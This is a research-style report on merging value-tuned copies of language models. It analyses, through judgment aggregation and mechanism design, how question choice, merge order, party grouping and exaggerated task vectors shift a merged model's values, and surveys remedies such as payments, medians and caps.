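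In an earlier method, described in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept all the data but tuned the copies in sequence, penalising each new task vector for statistical dependence on the earlier ones. They also let each mixing weight take any value between 0 and 1, without requiring the weights to add up to 1. Without the penalty or the free weights, the merged model scored −0.14 on helpfulness and 0.10 on harmlessness. The penalty alone raised these scores to 1.56 and 0.52, and both changes together raised them to 1.66 and 0.61. The tuning was not fully separate, because each party after the first needed the earlier parties' task vectors.

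The size of that improvement is uncertain because a plain merge scored −0.14 on helpfulness in this study and 1.62 in the later one, although both used the same base model, dataset and kind of reward model. The two studies used different test requests, and the choice of mixing weights may explain much of the gap.

Decorrelation also makes the directions of the task vectors less alike, while filtering makes them more alike, so a good merge evidently doesn't require a shared direction in parameters. Both methods bring the copies closer together, which fits the general finding that merging gets less reliable the farther apart the copies are.

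Merging models that are each safe has sometimes produced a less safe model, so a merged model may not follow a commitment that all the parties share, even when every party's copy follows it.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested a merged model's premises and conclusion separately. Doing so would take little compute by current standards, since it needs only a few lightly tuned copies of a small model. The experiment could use invented remedies, so that the base model has no learned judgments about them, and describe each with a risk and a usefulness from 1 to 10. Three parties would share the rule "recommend a remedy if and only if it is safe and helpful" but apply different standards.

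| | Calls a remedy safe if its risk is | Calls a remedy helpful if its usefulness is |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 7 or less | 8 or more |
| Party 2 | 3 or less | 4 or more |
| Party 3 | 7 or less | 4 or more |

A remedy with risk 5 and usefulness 6 reproduces the evaluators' judgments exactly. So do 16 of the 100 possible combinations of risk and usefulness. The experiment could then proceed as follows:

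1. Tune three sets of copies: one on the parties' recommendations only, one on their judgments about safety and helpfulness only, and one on both.
2. Check on new remedies that each copy applies its party's standards, and record how often it breaks the shared rule.
3. Merge each set with equal mixing weights. For comparison, average the copies' logits directly and train one model on all the data.
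4. Ask every model, in separate conversations, whether each remedy is safe, whether it is helpful and whether to recommend it.

On the 16 disputed combinations, the second view predicts that a merged model will call a remedy safe and helpful and recommend it. A model that calls the remedy safe and helpful but doesn't recommend it reproduces the paradox. If the result depends on which judgments the copies learned from, the parties could choose a procedure through their training data. With 400 test remedies, the standard error of each rate would be at most 2.5 percentage points.

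Majority voting and averaging could give different results for other remedies. If a remedy has risk 7 and usefulness 4, two of the three parties call it safe and two call it helpful. But if the merge averages the parties' standards, it will accept risks only up to about 5.7 and require a usefulness of at least 5.3, so it will reject the remedy on both counts.

To test whether merging loses agreement, the researchers need remedies on which all three parties agree and the base model gives the opposite answer. Otherwise, a merged model that had drifted back towards the base model would appear to have kept the agreement. The researchers could also add a third premise, such as whether a remedy is affordable, and have each party reject the same remedy on a different ground, like the employees deciding on the safety device. A merged model that recommended such a remedy would be acting like a premise-based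 committee. If it rejected remedies that all the parties accept for the same reasons, no voting procedure that respects unanimity could justify the result.

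## How the choice of questions can change the merged values

In the experiment with remedies, the researchers choose three questions in advance. In a committee, the person who chooses the questions can sometimes decide the answer, even if every member votes honestly. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank whose board votes by majority on whether prices will rise. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members disagree. The chair therefore replaces that proposition on the agenda with two others.

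| | Will the economy grow? | If the economy grows, will prices rise? | Will prices rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The board accepts both new propositions, which together imply that prices will rise. The same manipulation works on the three evaluators, who withhold the output if they are asked only about the conclusion but commit themselves to giving it if they are asked only about the premises.

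### Which rules resist a change of agenda

Dietrich defines the *scope* of an agenda as everything that the group's judgments on it settle, including propositions that nobody voted on. For example, the scope of an agenda of "safe" and "helpful" includes "give the output". A rule can resist a change of agenda to different degrees, and Dietrich proves what each degree requires.

| Insensitivity to the agenda | What a change of agenda can't reverse | Rules that qualify |
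|---|---|---|
| Basic | the group's judgment on a proposition that is on both agendas | on richly connected agendas, only dictatorships, if the rule respects unanimity |
| Full | any judgment in the scope of both agendas | on agendas with more than one issue, only dictatorships and rules that ignore the members' views |
| Focal | a judgment in both scopes that every member shares | only rules that always adopt some member's complete judgments, if the rule respects unanimity |

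In the central bank example, majority voting passes the basic test because the two agendas share no propositions, but it fails the full test.

Basic insensitivity requires independence, since a judgment that depends on other propositions can change when the chair adds or removes them. Focal insensitivity requires *implicit consensus preservation*, which means that if every member's judgments imply some proposition in the scope, the group's judgments must imply it too. Ordinary unanimity covers only the propositions on the agenda. For example, each evaluator thinks the disputed output is safe or helpful, so a vote on "safe or helpful" would have passed unanimously if the chair had held one. But under the rule that gives every evaluator a veto, the group judges the output unsafe and unhelpful.

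Dietrich proves that in groups of three or more, only dictatorships satisfy both independence and implicit consensus preservation, unless the agenda has at most two issues or is *nested*. In a nested agenda, the propositions form a single scale, such as "prices will rise by at most 1%", "by at most 2%" and so on. Parties who disagree only about how much risk to accept have a nested agenda, and majority voting works for them. The evaluators' agenda has more than two issues and isn't nested, so this theorem applies to it, although the earlier theorems about dictators did not.

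A rule without independence can fail even the basic test. For example (this one isn't in Dietrich's paper), suppose the group adopts the consistent set of judgments closest to what the members reported. On the original agenda, the three evaluators' sets tie. If someone adds a paraphrase of each premise, such as "the output is harmless" and "the output is useful", evaluator 3's set differs from the reports in six places in total and each of the other two sets in seven, so the group gives the output. If someone instead adds a paraphrase of the conclusion, evaluator 3's total is six and the others' are five, so the group withholds it.

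Once an engineer has merged the copies, adding a question in a separate conversation can't change the merged model's answer to another question. If merging averages the copies' logits exactly, independence holds because each answer depends only on the copies' answers to that question, though the merged model's answers may contradict each other. But a tester who asks only about safety and helpfulness will infer that the merged model favours giving the disputed output, while a tester who asks only for the output will infer the opposite. Other people's choices have also determined many of the questions before any tester starts.

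### What each party's copy learns from

Each party, or the developer who supplies its training data, chooses the requests used to tune its copy of the model. In a plain merge, a party that never trained on a topic in effect contributes the base model's behavior on that topic. Suppose the base model is equally likely to answer or refuse a certain kind of request, party 1 tunes the log-odds of answering to +3, and parties 2 and 3 tune them to −3. If merging averages the logits, a merge with equal weights answers 27% of the time. If parties 2 and 3 had left such requests out of their training, and the rest of their training had no effect on how their copies handled them, the merged model would answer 73% of the time.

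The ranking of responses also depends on which candidates are in the pool, because reward learning ranks each response by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. In the earlier example with 23 evaluators, response C beats a random rival 54% of the time and B 52%. Adding a near-copy of C, so similar that the evaluators split evenly between the two, moves B into first place, with 53.6% of its comparisons won to C's 52.9%. This happens because B now has two rivals it usually beats instead of one, while C's big lead over A counts for less.

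Near-copies are common because language models usually generate the candidates. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's samples cluster around a few answers, each worded in many ways. How many versions of each answer appear therefore depends on sampling and filtering as much as on what people prefer.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning isn't robust to such near-copies. In some cases, adding one changes the learned rewards by more than a fixed amount, however close the copy is to the original. They also had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions scored those about romance highest, but when they added near-copies, the descriptions about art scored highest. They acknowledge that this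 experiment doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in real data.

Their repair weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other candidate. Training then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses. For example, if responses are points in a unit square, candidates at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The copy gets 0.395 and the original 0.025, for a total of 0.42, which is little more than the original's 0.375 alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to near-copies if people value similar responses similarly. In the Paris test, it gave each topic about the same average reward with and without the copies.

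The repair depends on a measure of similarity, so someone has to decide how to turn responses into points, how to measure the distance between them and what counts as the space of possible responses. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to those choices, and parties with different values may not agree on them. A refusal and the same refusal followed by a helpline number are nearly identical as text, but a party concerned with suicide prevention could value them very differently. If each party tunes its own copy with its own measure, a response may count as a duplicate in one copy and as a distinct option in another.

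### Test questions and the grouping of people

If the parties haven't agreed on mixing weights, an engineer can try several sets and keep the one that scores best on a set of test questions, as Ghari and colleagues did with seven sets of weights. The engineer's choice of questions then affects which weights are kept. Suppose the engineer marks n₁ questions by party 1's standards and n₂ by party 2's, and each party's score falls with the square of the merged model's distance from that party's copy. The weight on party 1's copy that gives the best overall score is then n₁/(n₁ + n₂). With 50 questions each, this weight is 1/2. Adding 50 paraphrases of party 1's questions raises it to 2/3.

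Disputes over yes-or-no answers are even more sensitive to the choice of questions. If one party's gain is always the other's loss, and the engineer marks 51 questions by party 1's standards and 49 by party 2's, the engineer gets the best score by using party 1's copy alone.

Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, proposes a general remedy for duplicates. Its intended uses include weighting benchmark tasks and the questions in voting advice tools. Similar items share their weight, so adding a paraphrase adds little weight overall. The remedy also needs an agreed measure of similarity.

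Whoever organizes the merge decides how people are grouped into parties, and this grouping can change the result. If two parties tune the log-odds of an output to +1 and −1, merging them with equal weight gives log-odds of 0, so the model gives the output half the time. If the first party splits into two parties with the same values, the average becomes (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3, and the merged model gives the output 58% of the time. Splitting a value can have the same effect. In MAPES, honesty and truthfulness had separate experts, which arguably counted one concern twice.

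Grouping people into parties can also make the merged model favour an output that most of them oppose. Suppose four people out of nine want the output and five oppose it. Each party's copy gives the output log-odds of +1 if most of the party's members want it and −1 if most oppose it. If two parties each have two supporters and one opponent, and a third has three opponents, the copies' log-odds are +1, +1 and −1, so the merged model favours the output.

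Weighting parties by size doesn't solve the problem, because preferences combine differently within a party than between parties. Reward learning within a party fits how often its members choose each response, which averages their probabilities, while merging averages log-odds, at least approximately. Suppose one person has log-odds of +4 for an output, two others have −1, and each party's copy of the model matches its members' average probability. If the two opponents form one party with twice the supporter's weight, the merged model gives the output 66% of the time. If the supporter instead shares a party with one opponent, and that party has twice the other opponent's weight, the merged model gives the output about 50% of the time.

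### The order of merging

An engineer who merges copies two at a time also has to choose an order. If the engineer averages party A's copy with party B's and then averages the result with party C's, C gets half the weight and A and B get a quarter each. Suppose A and B have log-odds of +1 and C has −1.

| How the engineer merges | Weights of A, B and C | Merged log-odds | Chance of giving the output |
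|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | +1/3 | 58% |
| A with B, then C | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0 | 50% |
| B with C, then A | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | +1/2 | 62% |

With ten parties, the last would have half the weight and the first two 1/512 each. Plain averaging easily avoids this by giving the second copy a weight of 1/2 when it joins, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4, and so on. The result is then the same whatever order the copies join in.

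With more elaborate merging rules, the result can depend on the order in which models are merged, in ways that no choice of weights removes. *SimMerge* describes a system that learns which order to use when merging three or four language models. Its developers compared the learned order with a random one, using the same sequence of merging rules, and measured how much of the performance gap between an auxiliary model and an expert each merge closed. The learned order closed 47 percentage points more of the gap on code, 21 more on answering from retrieved documents, 16 more on mathematics and 11 more on multilingual tasks.

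The order of merging can favour early copies instead of late ones. *Optimal Brain Iterative Merging* (2025) reports an average of 40.9 on two mathematics tests when a mathematics model was merged first, and 31.9 when it was merged last. Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, found a similar pattern in copies of an image model tuned on eight tasks. When copies were merged one at a time, and each new copy was stripped of whatever overlapped with those already merged, average accuracy was 69.6%, with 99.6% on an early task and 36.1% on a late one. Xia's joint method removes each copy's overlap with all the others, so order doesn't matter, and its average accuracy was 88.0%. But it did badly on a language model, so it isn't a ready solution for parties who disagree about values.

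Other evidence suggests that order matters less in large merges. In their study of scaling laws, Wang and colleagues varied the order of the experts for one merging rule. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the gap in prediction error between the best and worst orders fell from about 0.086 to 0.015 as the number of experts rose from one to eight. But order can still change who benefits, even when the average is stable. *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) tests all 120 orders of five experts under an order-dependent rule and finds that the average over five tasks is fairly stable, while scores on single tasks vary more. Similarly, a party that cares about one disputed topic may see its results vary more than the average does.

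### Asking for reasons first

Users set the last part of the agenda by choosing what to ask and in what order. A language model's answer depends on all the text before it, including its own earlier answers, so asking a merged model for its reasons first can turn a conclusion-based answer into a premise-based one. This is an unpublished derivation that assumes merging averages the copies' logits.

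In the earlier example with separate conversations, the merged model accepts each premise with probability 0.68 but gives the output with probability 0.32. Now suppose a user asks the model to assess safety and helpfulness before deciding. If the model always states its most likely answer, it writes that the output is safe and helpful. All three copies have learned the shared rule, so suppose that each gives an output with probability 0.95 after text that calls it safe and helpful, and 0.05 after any other assessment. The copies now agree, so the merged model gives the output with probability 0.95, up from 0.32. If it instead samples its assessments according to their probabilities, it gives the output 46% of the time.

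The argument could fail if each copy keeps its own verdict regardless of the text. Suppose instead that reading "safe and helpful" multiplies every copy's odds of giving the output by the same factor. The merged model then gives the output more often than not if the factor is above about 2.1. More confident copies require a larger factor. If their log-odds were ±10 instead of about ±2.2, it would have to be above 28.

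Some judgment aggregation rules decide propositions one at a time and accept whatever the earlier decisions imply. Dietrich cites work by List and others on how someone can manipulate the result by choosing the order. The evaluators give the output if they vote on the premises first, but withhold it if they vote on the conclusion first. In that case, they then accept whichever premise comes next and have to reject the other, so the order also determines whether the official reason is "unsafe" or "unhelpful".

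No published experiment appears to test this in merged models, but ordinary models' moral verdicts depend on whether the models give their reasons first. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 and 2025 everyday dilemmas from an online forum. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, compared with about 8% when the models answered the same prompt again. It also raised the share of verdicts that blamed everyone or no one from 15.2% to 20.5%. But moving the same instructions elsewhere in the prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts, so much of the effect may come from general sensitivity to format.

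A model can also give different kinds of reasons before a decision than after it. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 versions of the trolley problem, a dilemma about whom to save, in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* The models appealed more to duties and fairness when reasoning before the decision, and more to consequences when explaining it afterward.

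Extended reasoning can have a small effect on moral verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five newer models' instant answers with their answers after extended reasoning. Between 1% and 9% of verdicts changed, and the models changed the ethical theory they cited more often than the verdict.

Question order affects people too. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, cites a 1997 poll in which 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports a survey experiment on affordable housing in which question order shifted the estimates from four open models, while the shift among people was too small to distinguish from zero. The paper doesn't directly test whether the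 models were more sensitive than people.

The derivation depends on a more specific effect, that a model's own earlier answer changes its next one. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this effect in 22 open models. Each model saw a question such as "Is chess a sport?" with "yes" or "no" already filled in as its own answer, then answered a different question about chess. In most of the models, the first answer changed the probability of "yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. The direction varied, and in some models a "yes" usually made the next "yes" less likely.

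Tuning affects whether a "yes" to one question makes a "yes" to the next more or less likely. Armstrong measured how "yes" and "no" answers differ inside each model, then pushed the model's internal state towards "yes". In one base model, this never lowered the chance of a "yes" to the next question. It lowered that chance for 14% of questions in one tuned version of the model and for 96% in another. In the second tuned version, changing only the instructions raised the share of question pairs whose answers pulled in the same direction from 12% to 81%. Parties' copies of one base model may therefore react in opposite ways to the same written reasons, and a merge would average those reactions. However, Armstrong's questions were not premises of one another, so copies trained on an explicit rule might react more uniformly.

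Measuring such effects also takes care. Kang tested the version with the 96% figure and found that, when forced to answer yes or no, it gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. Such extreme probabilities reveal little about how a model balances competing considerations, and small shifts in its log-odds may not change its answers.

Researchers could test the derivation in the remedies experiment by asking the three questions in one conversation, once with safety and helpfulness first and once with the recommendation first. On the 16 disputed combinations, the merged model should recommend more remedies when the safety and helpfulness questions come first. Each party's own copy should recommend about the same number in both orders, because its recommendations already agree with its answers on safety and helpfulness. If the copies' recommendations shifted as much as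 the merged model's, the cause would be a general sensitivity to question order, not the merge.

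## Whether a party gains by exaggerating its values

Organisers and users can change a merged model's values through the questions they choose, and a party can change them by handing in a copy that overstates what it wants. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List studied the same temptation to misreport among committee members. They call a rule for combining judgments *manipulable* if a member who disagrees with the group about some proposition can ever make the group's judgment on it match their own by submitting false judgments.

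An evaluator can manipulate the premise-based procedure by voting dishonestly. If all three evaluators vote honestly, the group gives the disputed output, which evaluator 1 wants to withhold as unhelpful. If evaluator 1 falsely calls it unsafe, the group votes two to one that it is unsafe and withholds it. The conclusion-based procedure can't be manipulated in this way, because evaluators 1 and 2 can do no better than vote honestly to withhold the output.

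### Honest voting in committees

Dietrich and List prove that a rule covering every combination of consistent judgments is non-manipulable exactly when it satisfies independence and is *monotonic*, meaning that extra support for a proposition never makes the group drop it. Another impossibility theorem follows for richly connected agendas, where only dictatorships are non-manipulable, always give consistent and complete judgments, and let the members' views make a difference to every proposition. This theorem is the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that, in elections with three or more possible winners, only a dictatorship never rewards a dishonest vote.

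The impossibility theorem applies to the evaluators if they also vote on their safe-and-helpful rule. If they treat that rule as fixed, they can avoid both manipulation and a dictator by letting any evaluator veto any "yes". Conclusion-based voting also avoids the theorem, because it leaves the premises undecided.

A party that can manipulate the group's judgment may have no reason to do so. Its reasons depend on what it wants the group to conclude, which can differ from what it believes. Dietrich and List mention an oil company's owner who believes that carbon emissions warm the planet but doesn't want the group to conclude so. What people want the group to judge therefore has to be assumed separately from their beliefs. If members care only that the group agrees with them on the premises, premise-based voting gives them no reason to vote falsely, because each premise gets its own majority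 vote and a false vote can only move the result away from the voter's own view.

If members care only about the outcome, each does best by accepting every premise if they want the conclusion and rejecting every premise if they don't. Each premise then gets as many votes as the conclusion would have, so voting on the premises gives the same verdict as voting on the conclusion. Evaluators 1 and 2 would both call the output unsafe and unhelpful, and the group would withhold it for those stated reasons, although two of the three privately think it safe and two think it helpful. The main argument for deciding by premises was that it gives the public real reasons, but the stated reasons are false when members vote this way.

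A profitable lie can be hard to find on complicated agendas. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) proves that finding one under the premise-based procedure is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the proof applies to members who want as many of the group's judgments as possible to match their own, and an evaluator who cares only about the outcome can find a profitable lie without calculation.

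### Openings in each kind of merge

Even if merging averages conclusions, it is less safe than conclusion-based voting, because a party can exaggerate a log-odds but not a yes-or-no vote. The party can be truthful about which output it prefers and overstate only how strongly it prefers it.

If merging averages premises, a party can exaggerate without changing any of its copy's answers. In the small network with the steep function, evaluator 1 could reverse the merged model's decision by tuning "helpful" to −3 instead of −1, and a tester who questioned evaluator 1's copy would find nothing wrong.

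If a merging method chooses each parameter's sign by adding up the sizes of the parties' changes in each direction, as TIES-Merging does, a party can determine more of the signs by making all its changes larger. Trimming doesn't prevent this, because it keeps a fixed share of each party's changes, however large they are overall.

Parties can manipulate some explicit rules too. In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 evaluators, response C beats B by one point under the Borda count. If two of the nine evaluators who rank the responses B, C, A report B, A, C instead, C loses two points and B, their favourite, wins. If all nine do this, A, their least favourite, wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count, such as those that always elect a response that beats every other by majority.

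### Lengthening a task vector

Merging makes exaggeration easy, because a party can multiply its task vector by two without further training. The table continues the example in which two parties with log-odds of +2 and −1 merge with equal weights. It assumes that log-odds change in proportion to parameters.

| Party 1's log-odds | Party 2's log-odds | Merged log-odds | Chance of output A |
|---|---|---|---|
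| +2 | −1 | +0.5 | 62% |
| +4 (doubled) | −1 | +1.5 | 82% |
| +4 (doubled) | −3 (tripled) | +0.5 | 62% |
| +20 (ten times) | −10 (ten times) | +5 | 99% |

If party 1 doubles its vector, party 2 has to triple its own to undo the effect. If both exaggerate by the same factor, the party that started with the stronger preference gets nearly everything.

Even moderate parties can escalate. Suppose party 1 wants the merged log-odds to be exactly +2 and party 2 wants exactly −1. If party 2 submits −1, party 1 can get +2 by submitting +5. Party 2 can then restore −1 by submitting −7, to which party 1's best reply is +11, and so on without end. In practice the proportional approximation would fail at some point, and the merged model might stop working for everyone.

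Experiments on image models suggest how much the length of a task vector matters. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) tuned copies of CLIP on eight tasks and found that a learning rate ten times higher made the task vectors five to seven times longer. Merging one such copy with seven ordinary ones, instead of merging eight ordinary ones, lowered average accuracy from 70.4% to 63.6% using added task vectors and from 74.0% to 59.1% using TIES-Merging. They explain the drop by noting that if two task vectors are at right angles and one is six times longer, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the longer vector and 0.16 with the shorter one. The experiment shows that unequal lengths lower average accuracy, but they don't report whether the task with the longer vector did better, so it doesn't prove that a party gains by exaggerating.

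The same paper also found that merging works better when the copies are overconfident. Training every copy to give less extreme probabilities lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 51.0% when the copies were merged by adding their task vectors. The paper recommends making copies overconfident before the merge and correcting the merged model afterwards. An engineer who follows this advice asks every party to make its copy overconfident, which makes deliberate exaggeration harder to spot.

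A long task vector doesn't prove bad faith either, since its length can depend on the training method. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports that vectors from supervised tuning and from reinforcement learning differ so much in scale that standard merging methods become unreliable.

### Amplified updates in federated learning

In federated learning, participants train a shared model by sending updates, usually gradients, to a server that averages them. This is close to merging lightly tuned copies of a model. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that after one pass through the training data, a task vector is exactly a gradient with its sign reversed and its length rescaled, and that the match worsens with longer tuning.

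*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that a participant can gain by amplifying its updates even if it only wants a model that suits its own data. In one example, four participants want a single number x to be near 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the third cares three times as much as the others. Averaging their honest updates gives x = 1.25. If the first participant triples its gradients, x moves to about 0.94. Its own loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the third participant's rises from 3.69 to 5.39. In a related example about estimating averages, where many participants can all amplify their reports, everyone ends up with a larger error than if all had reported honestly.

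Zhang, Wei and Berry (2021), in *Faithful Edge Federated Learning*, find that the participants most tempted to tamper or leave are those with the least typical data and relatively many samples. In a merge of values, the counterpart would be a party with minority views and a lot of evidence for them.

### Charging for influence

Chakarov and colleagues propose charging participants for large updates. At each step, a participant pays in proportion to the difference between the squared length of its update and the average squared length of the others' updates. The payments add up to zero, so the server makes no profit. If each participant's loss has a single smooth minimum and the others are honest, a participant's best update is within a chosen margin ε of its honest one, and the most it can gain by lying is proportional to ε/N for N participants. The charge also removed the gain from amplification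 in tests on three small neural networks, where the theory's assumptions don't hold.

Applied to task vectors, this would charge each party for the length of its vector. An honest party whose values are far from the base model's would then pay the parties that are content with that model. Accordingly, Chakarov and colleagues' bound on the payments grows with the differences between participants. Parties might well object to paying because they disagree with the base model's developer.

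Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, instead propose charging each group for the harm its report does to the others. In their setup, groups report their sizes and rewards, and a developer tunes one model to maximize the weighted sum of rewards minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Rewards can't be negative, and each group's rewards must either add up to one or have a maximum of one, so a group can't exaggerate by multiplying them all by the same number. They prove that without the charge, a group that likes some responses more than others, and likes every response at least a little, still always gains by understating its reward for its least favourite. The proof assumes that the tuned model gives every response some chance. Under stronger smoothness conditions, they show that other groups are very likely to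 gain by lying too.

The proposed remedy is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which economists use in auctions. Each group pays for the loss its participation causes the others, which is the best total they could have had without it minus the total they get with it. Both totals include the training penalty.

In a small example with numbers made up for this report, group 1's rewards are 1 for response A, 0.6 for C and 0.2 for B, and group 2's are the reverse. The base model is equally likely to give each response, and the penalty is 0.25 times the KL divergence. If both groups report their rewards honestly, the tuned model still gives each response a third of the time. If group 1 instead reports 0 for B, the model gives B only 18% of the time.

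| Group 1's report | Its true expected reward | Its payment | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Reward for B understated | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

With this payment, each group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. If noise shifts the reported rewards by at most ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its rewards. Sun and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of training rules, including those with a KL penalty, any other payment that guarantees honesty differs from this one only by an amount the group can't influence. However, calculating exact payments requires an extra training run for each group.

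Their experiments come closest to the merges discussed here. They tuned copies of Llama-2 7B for harmlessness and humour, or for two qualities of summaries, merged them with various weights, and used the groups' reports to choose a merged model. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size, which requires no knowledge of the other group, or by exaggerating how much its rewards differed from the other group's. With payments, a group did best by reporting honestly in every published case. All the copies were tuned honestly, though, so the experiments don't show what happens when a party distorts its own tuning.

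Payments also measure how much each party cares by how much it would pay, which gives a common unit that preference data lack. But richer parties can pay more, so they get more influence over the model's values. A developer that sells tuning to departments of one company may accept that, but governments or religious communities that disagree about ethics probably wouldn't.

### Honesty without payments

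Conitzer and colleagues describe a case where using the median instead of the mean removes the incentive to exaggerate. Three evaluators rate a response 3, 6 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the first reports 0 instead of 3, the mean falls from 5 to 4, which is closer to what that evaluator wants, but the median stays at 6. The median is strategy-proof here as long as each evaluator only wants the group's rating to be close to their own. However, the first evaluator's rating has no effect on the median even when it is honest, whereas it lowers the mean from 6 to 5.

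Trying to protect the dissenter gives it more to gain by exaggerating. A rule that minimises the largest disagreement would choose 4.5, halfway between the lowest and highest ratings, but the dissenter can bring this down to exactly 3 by reporting 0. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) proves a similar conflict for yes-or-no judgments. If members want the group's judgments to match as many of their own as possible, rules that put the worst-off member first can't be strategy-proof.

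*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much reward is lost by keeping people honest when they compare responses. It assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features. In one example, labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second. Response A has features (½, ½) and response B has (¾, 0), so A has the higher total reward, 1 to ¾. Labeler 1 can pretend to dislike the second feature by reporting weights of (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). B then has the higher reported total, so the system chooses it, which raises labeler 1's reward from ½ to ¾ and leaves labeler 2 with nothing. Averaging the two labelers' weights ranks the responses in the same way, so the lie would also work in a merge of linear rewards.

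One proof shows that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method (one where no labeler gains by misreporting their preferences) with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof treats tuning as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, so the method must in effect either obey one labeler or choose between two fixed responses. With ten parties who disagree badly enough, a strategyproof method can lose 90% of the achievable reward.

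This result is less severe if the available policies can achieve any combination of average feature values within fixed limits, because each feature can then be settled separately, much like propositions with no logical connections. Under this assumption, Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of the labelers' estimated weights for each feature and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible estimates. With d features and n comparisons per labeler, the gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. With k labelers, the loss of average reward is at most of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n). The first term shrinks only as k grows, so the guarantee is weak for a merge of three or four parties.

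The median can also fail when people give feedback repeatedly and want influence for its own sake. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, show that labelers then try to submit whatever the median will be. Their alternative lowers each labeler's weight according to the squared error of past predictions, which makes honest reporting the best strategy without payments. But it requires a correct answer to compare predictions with, for which they use customers' later preferences. This suits factual disputes, but in a dispute about values it would let customers' preferences decide how much each party's values count.

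Parties could instead use one randomly chosen copy for each request. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a strategyproof method. A party's copy matters only when it is chosen, so the party does best by submitting the copy it wants. In the example with log-odds of +2 and −1, party 1 cannot raise the chance of output A above 63% by exaggerating. However, random choice gives up compromises that neither party ranks first but both find acceptable.

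### Medians and caps for parameters

An engineer could easily merge models by taking the median of the parties' values for each parameter instead of the average. There is some evidence that this helps, since Chakarov and colleagues found that amplified updates had less effect when the server used such medians. The median would also stop evaluator 1's hidden exaggeration in the small network, because the median of −3, +1 and +1 for "helpful" is +1. Evaluator 1 could still get the output withheld by tuning "safe" to −1, but its copy would then classify a safe output as unsafe, which a tester could notice. The median is therefore not strategy-proof for parties who care about outputs, but it can force them to misrepresent their values in ways that testers can detect.

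Taking the median of each parameter doesn't protect against exaggeration when there are two parties, because the usual median of two values is their average. With three parties who care about different things, the median removes most of what each one contributes. If each party changes a random 20% of the parameters, moving each up or down at random, the three together change 49% of them, but the median differs from the base model in only 5.6%.

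Taking the median of each weight can reverse a unanimous preference that averaging would keep. Suppose response D exceeds response C by one unit on each of three features, and the parties' weights are (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3). Every party gives D a reward one point higher than C. The average weights do too, but the median weights are (−1, −1, −1), which put D three points below C. Like the result of a vote on signs, the median result also depends on the coordinates in which the developer wrote the model.

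A cap on the length of task vectors would block simple scaling. But a party that cares little would still have reason to stretch its vector to the limit, so the vectors would tend to become equally long and no longer reflect real differences in how much the parties care. Parties could also still exaggerate by changing the direction of their vectors. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, labeler 1's lie still works if everyone's weights must have length one, because the reported totals become 0.53 for B and 0.50 for A. A party with two equally important concerns could also drop the one that other parties already support and put its whole length into the other, raising that component from 0.71 to 1.

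Shrinking a task vector to meet the cap can sharply reduce what its copy can do. Yoshida and colleagues repair this damage by training the shrunken copy to imitate the original, which raised TIES-Merging from 59.1% to 73.1% in their test. But imitation restores any exaggerated preferences along with the skills, even though the vector is shorter.

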